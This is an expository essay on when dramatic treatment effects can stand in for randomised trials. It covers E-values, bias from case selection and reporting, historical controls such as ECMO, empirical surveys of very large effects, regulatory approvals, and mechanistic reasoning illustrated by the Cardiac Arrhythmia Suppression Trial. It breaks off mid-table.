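It would take ten such disadvantages, all independent and all working in the same direction, to produce a ratio above 10. Confounders that weak cannot plausibly account for a dramatic effect. A single very strong confounder can still produce a spurious dramatic effect, as may happen with confounding by indication.

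A useless operation can appear to save lives if surgeons perform it only on patients strong enough to withstand it. If 80% of the patients who don't have the operation are frail, and frail patients die 60% of the time and strong ones 3% of the time, mortality is 48.6% without the operation and 3% with it. That gives a risk ratio of about 16 and an E-value of about 32. Despite the high E-value, frailty explains the whole difference, and any surgeon could identify it as a confounder.

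At the other extreme, who is exposed may be close to random. Zhang and Small describe a study of people who had lost a spouse or child in a car crash four to seven years earlier. To make hidden differences less likely, the researchers included only crashes for which the driver was not responsible. Of the bereaved, 31% had been unable to shake off the blues on at least three of the past seven days, compared with 10% of similar people who had not been bereaved. This ratio of about 3 seems more trustworthy than the ratio of 16 for the operation, because it is hard to think of anything that would both expose people to someone else's bad driving and make them depressed years later.

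### Objections to the E-value

Kaufman (2020) dismisses the E-value as a sensitivity analysis "dumbed down to a single number". The number depends only on the observed ratio, so it contains no information about which confounders exist or how strong they are. VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur (2019), in *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value*, accept that it adds no information beyond the ratio, but argue that few people can do the conversion in their heads. They also say that the meaning of an E-value depends on the outcome: an E-value of 2 may be more impressive for deaths from all causes than for suicide, because some known risk factors for suicide multiply the risk by five or even ten.

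Other critics worry that people will misread the E-value, but they disagree about the direction of the error. *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?* (Sjölander and Greenland, 2022) summarises both sides. Ioannidis and colleagues think a high E-value is falsely reassuring, since dozens of modest confounders could add up to a strong one. Greenland had argued that a low E-value can be unduly alarming, because a hidden confounder often overlaps with factors such as age and sex that researchers have already adjusted for. MacLehose and colleagues add that epidemiology has no history of plausible findings collapsing because someone later discovered an unsuspected confounder.

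Sjölander and Greenland show how both sides can be right, using the records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients. They compared later psychiatric diagnoses in patients who had taken anti-inflammatory painkillers and patients who had not. They assumed that the 14 possible confounders in the records were the only ones, so they could treat the ratio after adjusting for all 14, which was 1.15, as the true one. They then treated all 14 as if they had not been recorded.

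Without adjustment the ratio was 1.24, so the bias was only about 7%. Its E-value was 1.79, but the 14 confounders together had links of 9.93 with the exposure and 261 with the outcome. Anyone who put those figures into the formula would have concluded that the true ratio could be as low as 0.13. The links are so large because they compare extreme combinations of all 14 factors, however few patients have them. A group of ordinary confounders can therefore easily have links above a high E-value and still cause very little bias.

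VanderWeele and colleagues had already partly answered this. Researchers who will accept a nearly correct estimate can divide a confounder into a few broad bands, and five or six are often enough to remove at least 90% of the bias it causes. Comparing broad bands gives weaker associations than comparing extremes, so it makes more sense to set these associations against the E-value. They also reply to Ioannidis that researchers who know of several strong unmeasured confounders should look for better data. This is good advice, but it means a high E-value is strong evidence only when the study has already dealt with most of the confounding. The calculation seems most useful for testing a specific suspected confounder, as Cornfield and colleagues did with Fisher's gene.

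Some researchers use the E-value much less carefully. *Geotemporospatial and causal inferential epidemiological overview and survey of USA cannabis, cannabidiol*, a study of cannabis and cancer rates, gives an E-value of 1.25 as the usual threshold for a potentially causal effect. That corresponds to a risk ratio of only 1.04. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, say that the method's inventors never set cut-offs.

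VanderWeele and Mathur also discuss a survey of 87 articles that reported E-values. Only 34 named a specific confounder that the researchers had not accounted for, and 33 gave an E-value for the main estimate but not for the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect. Leaving out the second figure can be very misleading. In a study that Zhang and Small describe, women who consumed moderate amounts of caffeine in pregnancy were 2.3 times as likely to have a low-birth-weight baby, with a confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.2. The E-value is 4.0 for the estimate but only 1.4 for the lower limit. In a later randomised trial, coffee drinkers who switched to decaffeinated coffee in pregnancy were no less likely to have a small baby.

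### Biases that the formula misses

Ding and VanderWeele say their formula deals only with unmeasured confounding. It doesn't cover errors in measuring the outcome or biases in how cases enter a study, and either can produce a large ratio.

Measurement error alone can produce a large E-value. Suppose that 10% of patients recover with or without a treatment, and that hopeful doctors also record half of the treated patients who are still ill as recovered. The recorded recovery rate is 55% with treatment and 10% without it, a ratio of 5.5. The E-value is 10.5, even though the treated and untreated patients were identical.

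The selection of cases misled Linus Pauling. In 1976 he and Ewan Cameron compared 100 terminal cancer patients who took large doses of vitamin C with 1,000 similar patients who did not. Zhang and Small give the average survival as about 210 days with the vitamin and 50 days without it. William DeWys of the National Cancer Institute found evidence that doctors had declared the treated patients terminally ill much earlier in the course of their disease. A gap of 160 days would account for the whole difference in survival. Randomised trials later found that vitamin C had no effect on survival.

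Cornfield and colleagues needed a separate argument to answer Berkson, another critic, who had suggested that the way people entered the smoking studies might have biased the comparison. They reasoned that if it had, the gap between smokers and non-smokers should shrink over the years as the effect of the initial selection wore off. Zwahlen notes that the gap in lung cancer grew instead.

Selective reporting can create much larger ratios than these. Suppose that a condition clears up by itself within a day in 1% of patients, and that 1,000 doctors each try a useless remedy on one patient. About ten patients recover. Their doctors publish these cases, and the other 990 doctors publish nothing. The published record contains ten successes in ten attempts, compared with a known recovery rate of 1%, so the ratio is 100 and the E-value is about 200. This happens even though the treated patients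 were no different from anyone else and every published report is accurate.

Publishing a few of the failures would not help much. If 50 of the 990 were published, the published success rate would be ten in 60, or 17%, and the ratio would still be about 17. It would fall below ten only if more than 90 failures were published.

The largest ratio that selective reporting can produce is 1 divided by the rate of spontaneous recovery. This is 2 if half of patients recover anyway and 100 if one in a hundred does. Selective reporting can therefore mislead most when spontaneous recovery is rare, which is also when a real effect is easiest to see. But at a 1% recovery rate, each chance success takes about 100 attempts, so ten published successes are hard to explain by selective reporting if only 50 people have ever used the remedy.

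A trial guards against this bias because the investigators list the patients before they know the results and must account for all of them. A register in which doctors enter every patient at the time of treatment would give the same protection without randomisation, as would an automatic log of every use of an emergency device.

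## How often large effects from weak studies hold up

Doctors who give a new treatment to every patient often compare the results with historical controls, patients from before the treatment existed. This avoids a bias of ordinary observational studies, in which some patients go untreated because doctors judge them too frail, but anything else that changed between the two periods can look like an effect of the treatment.

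### When earlier patients make a fair comparison

Suppose 30 of every 100 patients with an infection used to die. A hospital then buys a more sensitive test, which also picks up 100 mild cases, and two of those patients die. Mortality falls from 30% to 16%, although the doctors treat everyone as before.

A historical comparison is fair only if doctors diagnosed the disease in the same way in both periods, the patients were equally ill, and the rest of their care stayed the same. Doctors must also have given the new treatment to everyone who would have counted as a case before, which is probably the condition they are most likely to break. Worrall (2002), in *What Evidence in Evidence-Based Medicine?*, quotes the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Richard Peto, whose main objection to historical controls was that doctors may choose different patients for an exciting new treatment. They thought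 such selection could easily create a twofold difference in outcomes but not plausibly a tenfold one, which fits the rule of ten that Glasziou and colleagues proposed.

One of the great successes of historical controls involved an effect well below tenfold. Puerperal sepsis, an infection of the womb after childbirth, was a leading cause of death among new mothers until the 1930s. In 1936 Leonard Colebrook and Méave Kenny, doctors at Queen Charlotte's Hospital in London, reported on Prontosil, the first sulphonamide drug. In earlier years, more than a fifth of their patients with the most dangerous form of the infection had died. Three of the first 64 women given Prontosil died.

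The death rate had fallen by a factor of just over four. Chance is a poor explanation, because if the death rate had still been one in five, the probability of three or fewer deaths among 64 women would have been about 1 in 2,000. The comparison was also unusually clean, since the women were in the same hospital, laboratory cultures identified the same bacterium, and death is an unambiguous outcome. The most serious rival explanation was that the bacterium had become less dangerous by itself. But it would have had to do so just as the drug came into use, because that was when maternal death rates in England and Wales began a steep fall after barely improving for decades.

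### ECMO for newborns

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) does the work of the lungs by pumping blood out of the body, passing it along a membrane that adds oxygen and removes carbon dioxide, and returning it. In the late 1970s doctors began using it for newborns with persistent pulmonary hypertension, in which too little blood flows through the lungs. According to Worrall, more than 80% of these babies had died with conventional treatment, while Robert Bartlett's team in Michigan recorded a death rate below 20% over several years with ECMO.

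Bartlett's team expected most babies on ECMO to live and most others to die. They still felt "compelled" to run a randomised trial, because they thought their colleagues would give little weight to anything else. To limit the number of babies who went without ECMO, they used a design called "play the winner". It works like drawing balls from an urn that starts with one ball for each treatment. A random draw decides each baby's treatment. If the baby lives, the researchers add a ball for the same treatment, and if it dies, they add one for the other treatment.

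The first baby drew ECMO and lived, and the second drew conventional care and died. The urn then held three balls for ECMO and one for conventional care, and each further survivor on ECMO raised the odds of drawing ECMO again. The next eight babies all drew ECMO and lived, and the researchers then stopped, as planned. If every baby on ECMO survives, the probability of eight such draws in a row is 3 in 11. The researchers treated two more babies with ECMO outside the trial, and both lived. In total, all 11 babies on ECMO survived, and the only baby on conventional care died.

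A single death is almost no evidence about conventional care. If one of the 12 babies was going to die whatever the treatment, there was a 1 in 12 chance that it would be the one given conventional care. The result is impressive only when compared with the historical death rate. If 80% of the babies would otherwise have died, the probability that the other 11 would all survive is about 1 in 49 million. Even if the true figure was only 40%, it is about 1 in 275. The trial was supposed to replace historical controls, but its strength came almost entirely from them.

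Doctors then disagreed about whether anyone should run another trial. The ethical case for randomising depends on equipoise, which means genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. Without it, a doctor who randomises patients knowingly gives some of them worse care. Bartlett's team had largely lost their uncertainty before their trial began. However, many research ethicists think disagreement within the profession is enough to justify randomising, and doctors did disagree. James Ware and Michael Epstein found the trial unconvincing because only one patient had received standard therapy, and called further randomised trials difficult but necessary. Some commentators wanted to discourage unrandomised studies of new treatments, because promising early results make doctors and patients reluctant to join a randomised trial.

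Whether another trial was ethical therefore depended on how strong the existing evidence was. Worrall argues that the historical comparison was already strong enough to favour ECMO, which would make the next trial hard to defend. That trial was to end once four babies in either group had died. All nine babies on ECMO lived, and four of the ten on conventional care died. The centres then gave ECMO to another 20 babies, of whom 19 lived.

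This second result is less decisive than it looks, because if the same four babies would have died under either treatment, there was still about a 5% chance that all four would have been assigned to conventional care. The trial also gives reason to doubt the historical death rate. Only 40% of the babies on conventional care died, and if the true rate had been 80%, the chance of a result that good would have been less than 1 in 100. Worrall suggests that babies in both groups received better care than average, because trials tend to take place in large centres with excellent staff. That seems plausible, but it weakens his case, because the earlier babies in Michigan also had expert care, and some of their advantage over the historical babies may have come from the staff rather than from ECMO.

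The much larger UK Collaborative ECMO Trial (1996) randomly assigned 185 newborns with severe respiratory failure to ECMO at a specialist centre or to conventional care.

| | Deaths with conventional care | Deaths with ECMO |
|---|---|---|
| Historical comparison | More than 80% | Less than 20% |
| First American trial, with the two later babies | 1 of 1 | 0 of 11 |
| Second American trial | 4 of 10 (40%) | 0 of 9 |
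| British trial | 54 of 92 (59%) | 30 of 93 (32%) |

Bartlett's team were right that ECMO saves lives, but their historical comparison suggested a much larger benefit than the British trial did. In the historical figures, ECMO cut the death rate by at least 60 percentage points, to a quarter of its former level. In the British trial, it reduced the rate by 27 points, or a little under half. Some of the difference may be real, because the British babies had a wider range of illnesses. But even the British trial may have exaggerated the benefit, because the organisers stopped it early when the advantage became clear. The protocol *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit* explains that investigators are most likely to stop when random fluctuation has pushed the result upwards.

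In the British trial, 24 more babies died in the conventional group than in the ECMO group. But the difference between an effect of 60 points and one of 27 matters a great deal to doctors who must decide which babies to send for ECMO. The treatment needs blood thinners, which can cause bleeding in the brain, and a sick newborn may have to travel a long way to a centre that offers it.

### Very large effects in small trials

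*Empirical Evaluation of Very Large Treatment Effects of Medical Interventions* (Pereira, Horwitz and Ioannidis, 2012) is the largest survey of dramatic results in medicine, and ECMO stands out in it. The survey covered 85,002 forest plots with yes-or-no outcomes, taken from 3,082 Cochrane reviews. A forest plot is a chart of all the trials that measured one outcome of one comparison. Pereira and colleagues called an effect very large if its odds ratio was at least 5. The odds of recovery are the number of patients who recover divided by the number who don't, and the odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in the other. This standard is looser than it sounds, because a rise in recovery from 50% to 83% gives an odds ratio of about 5 but a relative risk of only 1.7.

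In 9.7% of the forest plots, the first published trial had found a statistically significant effect this large. In another 6.1%, only a later trial had. The researchers then randomly chose 250 topics from each of these groups and compared the large effect with the result of a meta-analysis, which pools all the trials on the topic.

| Trial with the very large effect | Share that shrank when pooled | Median odds ratio in that trial | Median odds ratio when pooled |
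|---|---|---|---|
| First on its topic | 90% | 11.88 | 4.20 |
| A later one | 98% | 10.02 | 2.60 |

The pooled figures include the striking trial itself, so the other trials by themselves must usually have found still less.

Much of this shrinkage follows from arithmetic. Suppose a trial has ten patients in each group and the treatment raises the recovery rate from 30% to 50%, an odds ratio of about 2.3. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for chance, would give a significant result only if the difference were at least as large as eight recoveries against two, an odds ratio of 16. A trial of that size can therefore detect the true effect only by exaggerating it about sevenfold or more. The trials that Pereira and colleagues flagged were small, with a median of 18 patients who had the outcome in first trials and 15 in later ones. Peto and colleagues (1976), in *Design and analysis of randomized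 clinical trials requiring prolonged observation*, had already warned that when only striking results are published, the first few publications will almost always overestimate a benefit, even a real one.

Very large effects held up in 46 of the 500 topics, where the pooled odds ratio was still at least 5 with a p-value below 0.001, though none of these topics concerned deaths. In the whole database, Pereira and colleagues found only one treatment with a large, well-supported benefit for survival, ECMO for newborns. Powell, Olivier and Prasad (2022), in *A novel trial methodology to test interventions with very large effect sizes*, describe this as one practice among more than 80,000. That overstates how rare such effects are, because the 80,000 are forest plots and a single review can contain dozens of them for the same treatment.

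An effect can shrink considerably and still be worth having, so Nagendran, Pereira and colleagues (2016), in *Very large treatment effects in randomised trials as an empirical marker*, asked whether doctors could skip further trials after one very large result. They required a relative risk of at least 5 or at most 0.2, and a later trial in which at least 200 patients had the outcome and at least 200 did not. Only 44 cases qualified. The later trial found a smaller effect in 43 of them, and no significant effect in the same direction in 19 (43%).

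Large trials confirmed the first result much more often when the evidence against chance was strong. They confirmed a benefit or harm in 19 of the 21 cases where the first result had a p-value below 0.001, but in only six of the other 23. This supports the separate condition on chance that Glasziou and colleagues set.

Peter McCulloch, who helped devise the rule of ten, also worked on the 2016 study. In *The role of randomised trials in surgery*, he writes that his team had hoped to find a threshold beyond which no further evidence was needed. They had to raise it to a twentyfold effect to eliminate failures, and only four trials in the Cochrane database exceeded that. Surgeons seldom manage to recruit enough patients for a large randomised trial, and he argues that small ones are so unreliable that surgeons may sometimes do better to start with a large observational study that follows patients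 forward from the operation.

Both surveys covered randomised trials, so they apply only indirectly to observational evidence. An observational study of the same size is equally vulnerable to chance and is also open to confounding, so its dramatic results probably hold up less often. But the surveys also leave out some of the treatments whose large effects are most likely to be real. According to Williams in *Studies reporting 'very large' effects of new medical interventions frequently wrong*, Ioannidis accepts that some treatments with very large effects never enter a trial, and gives the example of resuscitating someone who drops dead in the street. The 44 cases may also be unrepresentative, because investigators have most reason to organise a large trial when they doubt the first result.

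### Observational and randomised results side by side

A more direct test is to compare results for treatments that researchers have studied both with and without randomisation. Worrall reviews the early comparisons. In the 1970s and 1980s, Thomas Chalmers and colleagues found that studies with historical controls gave more favourable results than randomised trials of the same treatments. Regina Kunz and Andrew Oxman (1998) found that a lack of randomisation could distort estimates in either direction, making them more than 150% higher or up to 90% lower. Two reviews in 2000 were more favourable to observational studies. Kjell Benson and Arthur Hartz found little evidence that observational studies published after 1984 gave larger effects than randomised trials. John Concato and colleagues found that well-designed observational studies gave very similar results to randomised trials on average,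 and that results varied more between the randomised trials.

Worrall concludes that these later reviews refuted the claim that observational studies exaggerate. He also points out that every such comparison depends on assuming that the randomised result is correct. Both points are fair, but an average can hide large errors in individual studies. If half of all observational studies doubled the true effect and the other half halved it, the errors would cancel out on average even though every study was wrong by a factor of two.

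*Treatment effects in randomized and nonrandomized studies of pharmacological interventions* (Salcher-Konrad, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) compared observational studies of drugs with randomised trials, using meta-analyses published between 2009 and 2018. It found no consistent overall difference between them. In more than a third of the meta-analyses, however, the observational studies alone would have led to a different conclusion about the drug than the trials alone. Bias in observational studies of drugs therefore seems hard to predict rather than always favourable, so taking a fixed percentage off the result cannot correct for it.

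### Practices that doctors likened to parachutes

Many people who want to exempt a treatment from trials cite Smith and Pell's spoof and compare their treatment to a parachute, rather than starting with a statistical threshold. According to Powell and colleagues, Hayes and colleagues (2018) went through 822 articles that cited the spoof and found 35 that compared a particular medical practice to a parachute. Researchers had already run or begun randomised trials for 22 of the 35. The results favoured six of the practices, went against five and were mixed for another five. The remaining trials had halted or were still under way.

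Xu and Prasad (2022), in *The use and meaning of the parachute metaphor in biomedicine*, repeated the exercise for articles from 2016 to 2020. They found 21 new claims, 14 of which had been tested in a trial. Trials supported five, did not support seven, and gave mixed results for two. Across both studies, trials supported 11 of the 30 claims with results (37%). A few practices, such as stents for narrowed kidney arteries, are on both lists. Prasad also worked on both studies, so the second isn't an independent check on the first.

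Even the successes had much smaller effects than parachutes, which save nearly everyone who would otherwise die. The largest benefit in either study was 44 percentage points, for a drug that raises the number of platelets in the blood, and the smallest was about seven points.

Some of the verdicts are open to question. One article claimed it was common sense to scan critically ill patients by X-ray, CT or ultrasound. Xu and Prasad count this as refuted by a trial in patients with severe injuries, but that trial compared an immediate whole-body scan with ordinary imaging followed by selective scans. Both groups had imaging, so the trial can't show whether imaging is better than no imaging. Appendectomy, one of Worrall's examples, raises the same difficulty. Several randomised trials have since compared it with antibiotics. They suggest that some patients can avoid surgery, but give no reason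 to doubt that removing an inflamed appendix is better than doing nothing.

The 37% also leaves out every practice that has never been tested in a trial. In the earlier study, these included mechanical ventilation, emergency treatment of a blocked airway, and surgery to relieve bleeding that presses on the brain. The claims for these practices are among the most convincing on the list, which is probably why nobody has tested them in trials.

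Some of the other claims rested on little more than repetition. One concerned an operation to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*, a review of the evidence, maps citations across 51 follow-up studies. The studies cited one another heavily, while an article that questioned the operation received only two citations. A surgeon who read this literature would have seen the same belief repeated dozens of times with little new evidence for it.

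### Who agrees to jump

When a treatment fails in a trial, its defenders often reply that the trial enrolled the wrong patients. A joke trial shows how they could be right. In *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma when jumping from aircraft*, Yeh and colleagues (2018) approached 92 aircraft passengers and persuaded 23 to jump with either a parachute or an empty backpack, assigned at random. The volunteers jumped an average of 0.6 metres from aircraft parked on the ground, and nobody in either group died or suffered a major injury. The people who did not take part had been flying at an average of 9,146 metres and 800 kilometres an hour.

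Randomisation worked in the parachute trial, but its result is useless to anyone about to jump from a plane in flight. Doctors who believe in a treatment may likewise exclude the patients who seem to need it most from a trial and enrol only those who would do well without it. The trial then finds no benefit, even if the treatment saves the patients they excluded.

Supporters of useless treatments can use this defence too. According to Xu and Prasad, supporters of kidney artery stents used it to explain away disappointing trials, but no randomised trial has shown that the stents improve outcomes in any group of patients. Investigators can tell the cases apart by recording everyone they considered for the trial, including those who stayed out. Yeh and colleagues did this, so readers can see what went wrong by comparing the altitudes of those who joined and those who didn't. The defence fails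 if the patients left out of a real trial turn out to be about as ill as those who joined.

### Drugs approved without a randomised trial

Regulators have to decide case by case when an effect is large enough to do without a randomised trial. Razavi, Glasziou and colleagues (2019), in *US Food and Drug Administration Approvals of Drugs and Devices*, examined 677 applications to the Food and Drug Administration, which approved 68 of them without one. The average effect was a ratio of 6.30 where the agency asked for no further trials and 2.46 where it did. The agency evidently considered the size of the effect, but the researchers found no clear threshold above which it stopped asking for trials. The European Medicines Agency approved 51 of 723 drugs without randomised data between 1995 and 2015. The average odds ratio was 12.0 for uses where it wanted no further trial and 4.3 for the others.

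Dramatic effects were rare even among products that people already had reason to think exceptional. *When are RCTs Required for Breakthrough Drugs, HDEs?* (Mezher, 2019) describes the sample of 677 American applications as drugs that the agency had designated as breakthroughs, along with devices for rare conditions. Only 12 of the applications, fewer than one in 50, had a relative risk of 5 or more, and nine of those reached 10.

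Approval does not show that the evidence was right. Later trials would be a better test, but they are often missing. *Strength of clinical evidence leading to approval of novel cancer*, an analysis of 199 European approvals of cancer medicines, found that 40 lacked a supporting randomised trial. Investigators later ran one for only nine of the 40. Failed trials don't always change the decision. Omae, Onishi and colleagues (2022), in *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications*, found nine trials that failed to confirm an early approval. Of the 57 drug uses the FDA had approved this way, only one was withdrawn because of a failed trial, more than 11 years after its approval.

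Historical controls and fixed performance targets remain common for medical devices. Mooghali, Dhruva and colleagues (2025), in *Nonconcurrent Control Use in FDA Approval of High-Risk Medical Devices*, found that 51% of approvals of high-risk therapeutic devices from 2019 to 2023 relied on them. The agency's documents contained little explanation of why these comparisons were suitable. Without that explanation, nobody outside the agency can check whether the earlier patients were as ill as the later ones, which was also the most important question about the early ECMO figures.

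Powell and colleagues propose a way to avoid deciding once and for all, using the example of dostarlimab, a drug for a particular type of rectal cancer. In the first 12 patients treated, every tumour disappeared, and none needed surgery, radiotherapy or chemotherapy. Under their plan, doctors would randomly assign new patients to dostarlimab or one of two similar drugs, with nobody on standard care. If relapses on one drug exceeded a limit set in advance, such as 10%, doctors would stop using it. If all three drugs failed in this way, new patients would be randomly assigned to the best of them or to standard care. As long as the drugs keep succeeding, they can be compared with standard care only through historical data, but the plan has the advantage of making researchers say beforehand what result would change their minds.

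### Where a claimed parachute should start

The record of similar claims gives a starting probability for a new claim, before its own evidence is considered. The 30 tested examples suggest a starting probability of between a third and a half that a supposed parachute works at all, depending on how one counts the mixed results. That is no better than the record of ordinary new treatments, about half of which succeed in randomised trials. A starting probability of about 1 in 50 that the effect is dramatic seems generous.

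Because these two figures differ, the same evidence can show that a treatment probably works without showing that its effect is probably dramatic. Suppose a good case series is 20 times as likely to occur if a claim is true as if it is false. It would raise the probability that the treatment works from about 33% to 91%, but the probability that its effect is dramatic from 2% to only about 29%. A doctor could reasonably adopt the treatment on this evidence and still expect later studies to find a much smaller benefit, as happened with ECMO.

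These starting points come from claims that somebody thought worth testing, so they are probably too low for something like clearing a blocked airway. That case is different because doctors have seen what happens to people who can't breathe, and how quickly they recover once air gets through. A treatment without observations of that kind should keep the starting points from the tested claims. Comparing it to a parachute doesn't justify a higher one, since people had made the same comparison for all 30 tested claims.

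## When knowledge of how an intervention works can replace a trial

Doctors trust clearing a blocked airway partly because they have seen patients recover and partly because they know why it works. When an intervention has almost never been used, there are few recoveries to observe, and knowing how it works may be most of the evidence. But the surgeons who fitted grommets for glue ear also thought they understood why the operation worked, so confidence in an explanation is not enough to replace a trial.

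### From a mechanism to an outcome

Knowing how part of the body works is different from knowing what a treatment will do to a patient. *The use of mechanistic evidence in drug approval* distinguishes evidence *for* mechanisms from evidence *from* mechanisms. An experiment showing that oestrogen binds to cells in a blood vessel is evidence for a mechanism. Concluding that oestrogen pills therefore prevent heart attacks relies on evidence from that mechanism, which is much riskier.

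Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, argues that a description of a mechanism, even a true one, is not by itself evidence that a treatment works. The evidence is a chain of inference from the intervention to something patients care about, such as feeling better or living longer. For hormone replacement therapy, the chain was roughly that absorbed oestrogen binds to receptors on various cells, which lowers blood fats, widens blood vessels and makes clots less likely, so women who take it should have fewer heart attacks. Randomised trials contradicted this conclusion, even though the chain had looked convincing.

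Such chains fail mainly because researchers miss or misidentify a mechanism, or because a mechanism they have identified behaves unexpectedly when somebody intervenes. Howick cites a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are supposed to treat.

He therefore sets two requirements for mechanistic reasoning, which he had earlier developed with two colleagues (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2010), in *Evidence-based mechanistic reasoning*, illustrate them with three examples):

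- Researchers have identified the mechanisms that link the intervention to the outcome, and have established how those mechanisms behave when someone intervenes. Howick's phrase for this is that their knowledge is "not incomplete".
- The reasoning explicitly takes account of chance and complexity, including other pathways through which the intervention could cancel the benefit or do harm.

Nobody can prove that no unknown pathway exists, so Howick requires only a chain without obvious gaps. But a chain may have no obvious gaps only because nobody has looked hard for them. An enthusiast can therefore satisfy this standard too easily, which is also the weakness of Howick's rule about plausible confounders.

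### Short chains and long ones

Dislodging food from a choking person's windpipe works in very few steps. The food comes out, air reaches the lungs, and blood carries oxygen to the brain. Everyone present can see the food come out and hear the person breathe again. The rescuer might break the person's rib, but this risk is known and much less serious than suffocation.

A drug that prevents heart attacks has to pass through the gut and the liver, reach the right cells, change their behaviour and keep doing so for years, and researchers cannot directly observe most of this. If an intervention depends on a chain of two steps, and researchers are 98% sure of each, they can be 96% sure of the whole chain, provided their doubts about the steps are independent. With six steps at 90% each, the figure falls to 53%. Even that overstates how sure they can be of a benefit, because the intervention may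 also act through opposing pathways, which can reverse the benefit even when every step in the chain is correct.

Researchers can strengthen the case for a long causal chain by testing its parts. *The use of mechanistic reasoning in assessing coronavirus interventions* (2020) recommends showing that the mechanism operates in different kinds of tissue and in a range of species. Boosting the mechanism should increase the effect and blocking it should reduce the effect, at doses that could plausibly occur in a living body.

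Howick's example of reasoning that meets his standard also concerns an airway. A large goitre, or swollen thyroid gland, can obstruct the windpipe. Clinical studies had shown that radiotherapy shrinks goitres and is generally safe. Howick argues that, given these findings, the mechanics of breathing were enough to show that radiotherapy would help these patients breathe. In 2008, Bonnema and colleagues reported a clinical trial in which breathing improved. Howick suggests that the trial may have been unethical because the answer was already clear.

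The example is persuasive, but it supports only a narrow claim. Clinical studies supplied the evidence that radiotherapy shrinks goitres, so mechanistic reasoning replaced only a trial of the last step. Howick also notes that radiotherapy briefly makes the thyroid swell, and he claims only a longer-term benefit. Even slight swelling could kill a patient whose windpipe is almost closed, so the same reasoning can justify a planned treatment without justifying emergency use.

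### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s many doctors relied on a longer chain of reasoning to protect people who had survived a heart attack. Some survivors have premature ventricular beats, which are extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Maloney (1989) explains in an editorial, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, that a decade of studies had linked frequent premature beats to a higher risk of death, however well the patient's heart pumped. Many of these deaths are sudden and happen when the lower chambers beat too fast or too chaotically to pump blood. The drugs encainide and flecainide clearly suppressed premature beats, so doctors expected them to prevent some of the deaths. The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other.

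The chain had three assumptions:

1. The drugs suppress premature beats.
2. Premature beats help to cause the fatal rhythms, so suppressing them prevents deaths.
3. The drugs do nothing else that kills as many people as they save.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this reasoning. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, 27 centres began enrolling patients in June 1987 and planned to randomise 4,400. Eligible patients had at least six premature beats an hour and mild or no symptoms.

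All patients first tried encainide, flecainide or a third drug, moricizine, and knew that they were taking it. The investigators then randomised only those whose premature beats had been suppressed by a drug; 2 Minute Medicine's *The CAST trial* gives the reduction as 80 to 90%. Of the 2,309 patients who had entered the first phase by the end of March 1989, 1,727 (75%) responded and were randomised to a drug or a placebo, without they or their doctors knowing which.

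In April 1989 the trial's safety board reviewed the interim results and was surprised to find that far more patients had died on encainide and flecainide than on placebo. The investigators stopped giving patients either drug. The table combines the figures in *Preliminary report* (1989) with the final count, after an average follow-up of ten months, in *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991).

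| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, first report | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) |
| Deaths, final report | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |
| From abnormal heart rhythms | 43 | 16 |
| From other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| From other causes | 3 | 5 |

On the final figures, the drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients who took them. Moricizine seemed harmless at first, so the trial continued with that drug alone, but the investigators stopped this part early too. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who did not take it.

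Howick repeats an estimate that drugs of this kind killed more people every year than died in action in the entire Vietnam War. The trial doesn't support so high a figure for encainide and flecainide. If all 200,000 American users had faced the same added risk as the trial's patients, the drugs would have killed about 11,000 a year, compared with more than 40,000 Americans who died in action in Vietnam. Many users also had different heart conditions from the trial's patients.

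### The step that failed

The investigators randomised only patients who had responded to the drugs, so they already knew that the drugs suppressed premature beats in everyone they compared. The error was to assume that suppressing the beats would prevent deaths.

The excess of deaths shows that the drugs did harm through some pathway other than the suppression of premature beats. If the beats were only a sign of a damaged heart, suppressing them would have been useless, and about equal numbers would have died in each group. The final report called the mechanism unknown, but doctors already had a possible explanation, because they knew that these drugs could provoke dangerous rhythms in some patients. The labelling approved by the Food and Drug Administration acknowledged this risk, though Maloney complains that advertisements in medical journals had played it down.

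The reasoning behind the drugs would therefore have failed Howick's standard before the trial began, because doctors knew of an opposing pathway and had no evidence that its effect was smaller than the benefit they hoped for. The timing matters because a standard that could identify bad reasoning only after a trial could not replace one.

Doctors were also unlikely to notice the harm in their own practice. A doctor with 20 such patients would expect about 0.6 deaths in ten months without the drugs and 1.5 with them, which is too small a difference to notice. Survivors had similar rates of fainting, heart failure and non-fatal rhythm disturbances whether or not they took the drugs, so these problems gave little warning. Doctors could, however, see far fewer premature beats on the heart traces of patients taking the drugs.

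Of the 743 patients on placebo, 16 died of abnormal rhythms, so even if the drugs had prevented every such death, they would have saved about two in every hundred people who took them. A continuous treatment against a rare event has to be extremely safe, because even a small added risk falls on everyone who takes it. A defibrillator avoids this problem because doctors use it only on people who are already dying.

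### Direct, mechanistic and parallel evidence

People who judge an intervention usually have to combine several kinds of evidence. In a 1965 lecture, the statistician Austin Bradford Hill offered nine viewpoints for deciding whether an association is causal: strength, consistency, specificity, temporality, biological gradient, plausibility, coherence, experiment and analogy. Many textbooks call them criteria, but Aronson (2018), in *When I use a word . . . Austin Bradford Hill’s viewpoints*, objects that only one is strictly a criterion. That one must be temporality, because a cause cannot come after its effect. An association can lack any of the others and still be causal.

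In *The evolution of evidence hierarchies*, Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2009) revised the list and sorted it into direct, mechanistic and parallel evidence. The last column applies their guidelines to a person choking on food.

| Kind of evidence | Guidelines | Example |
|---|---|---|
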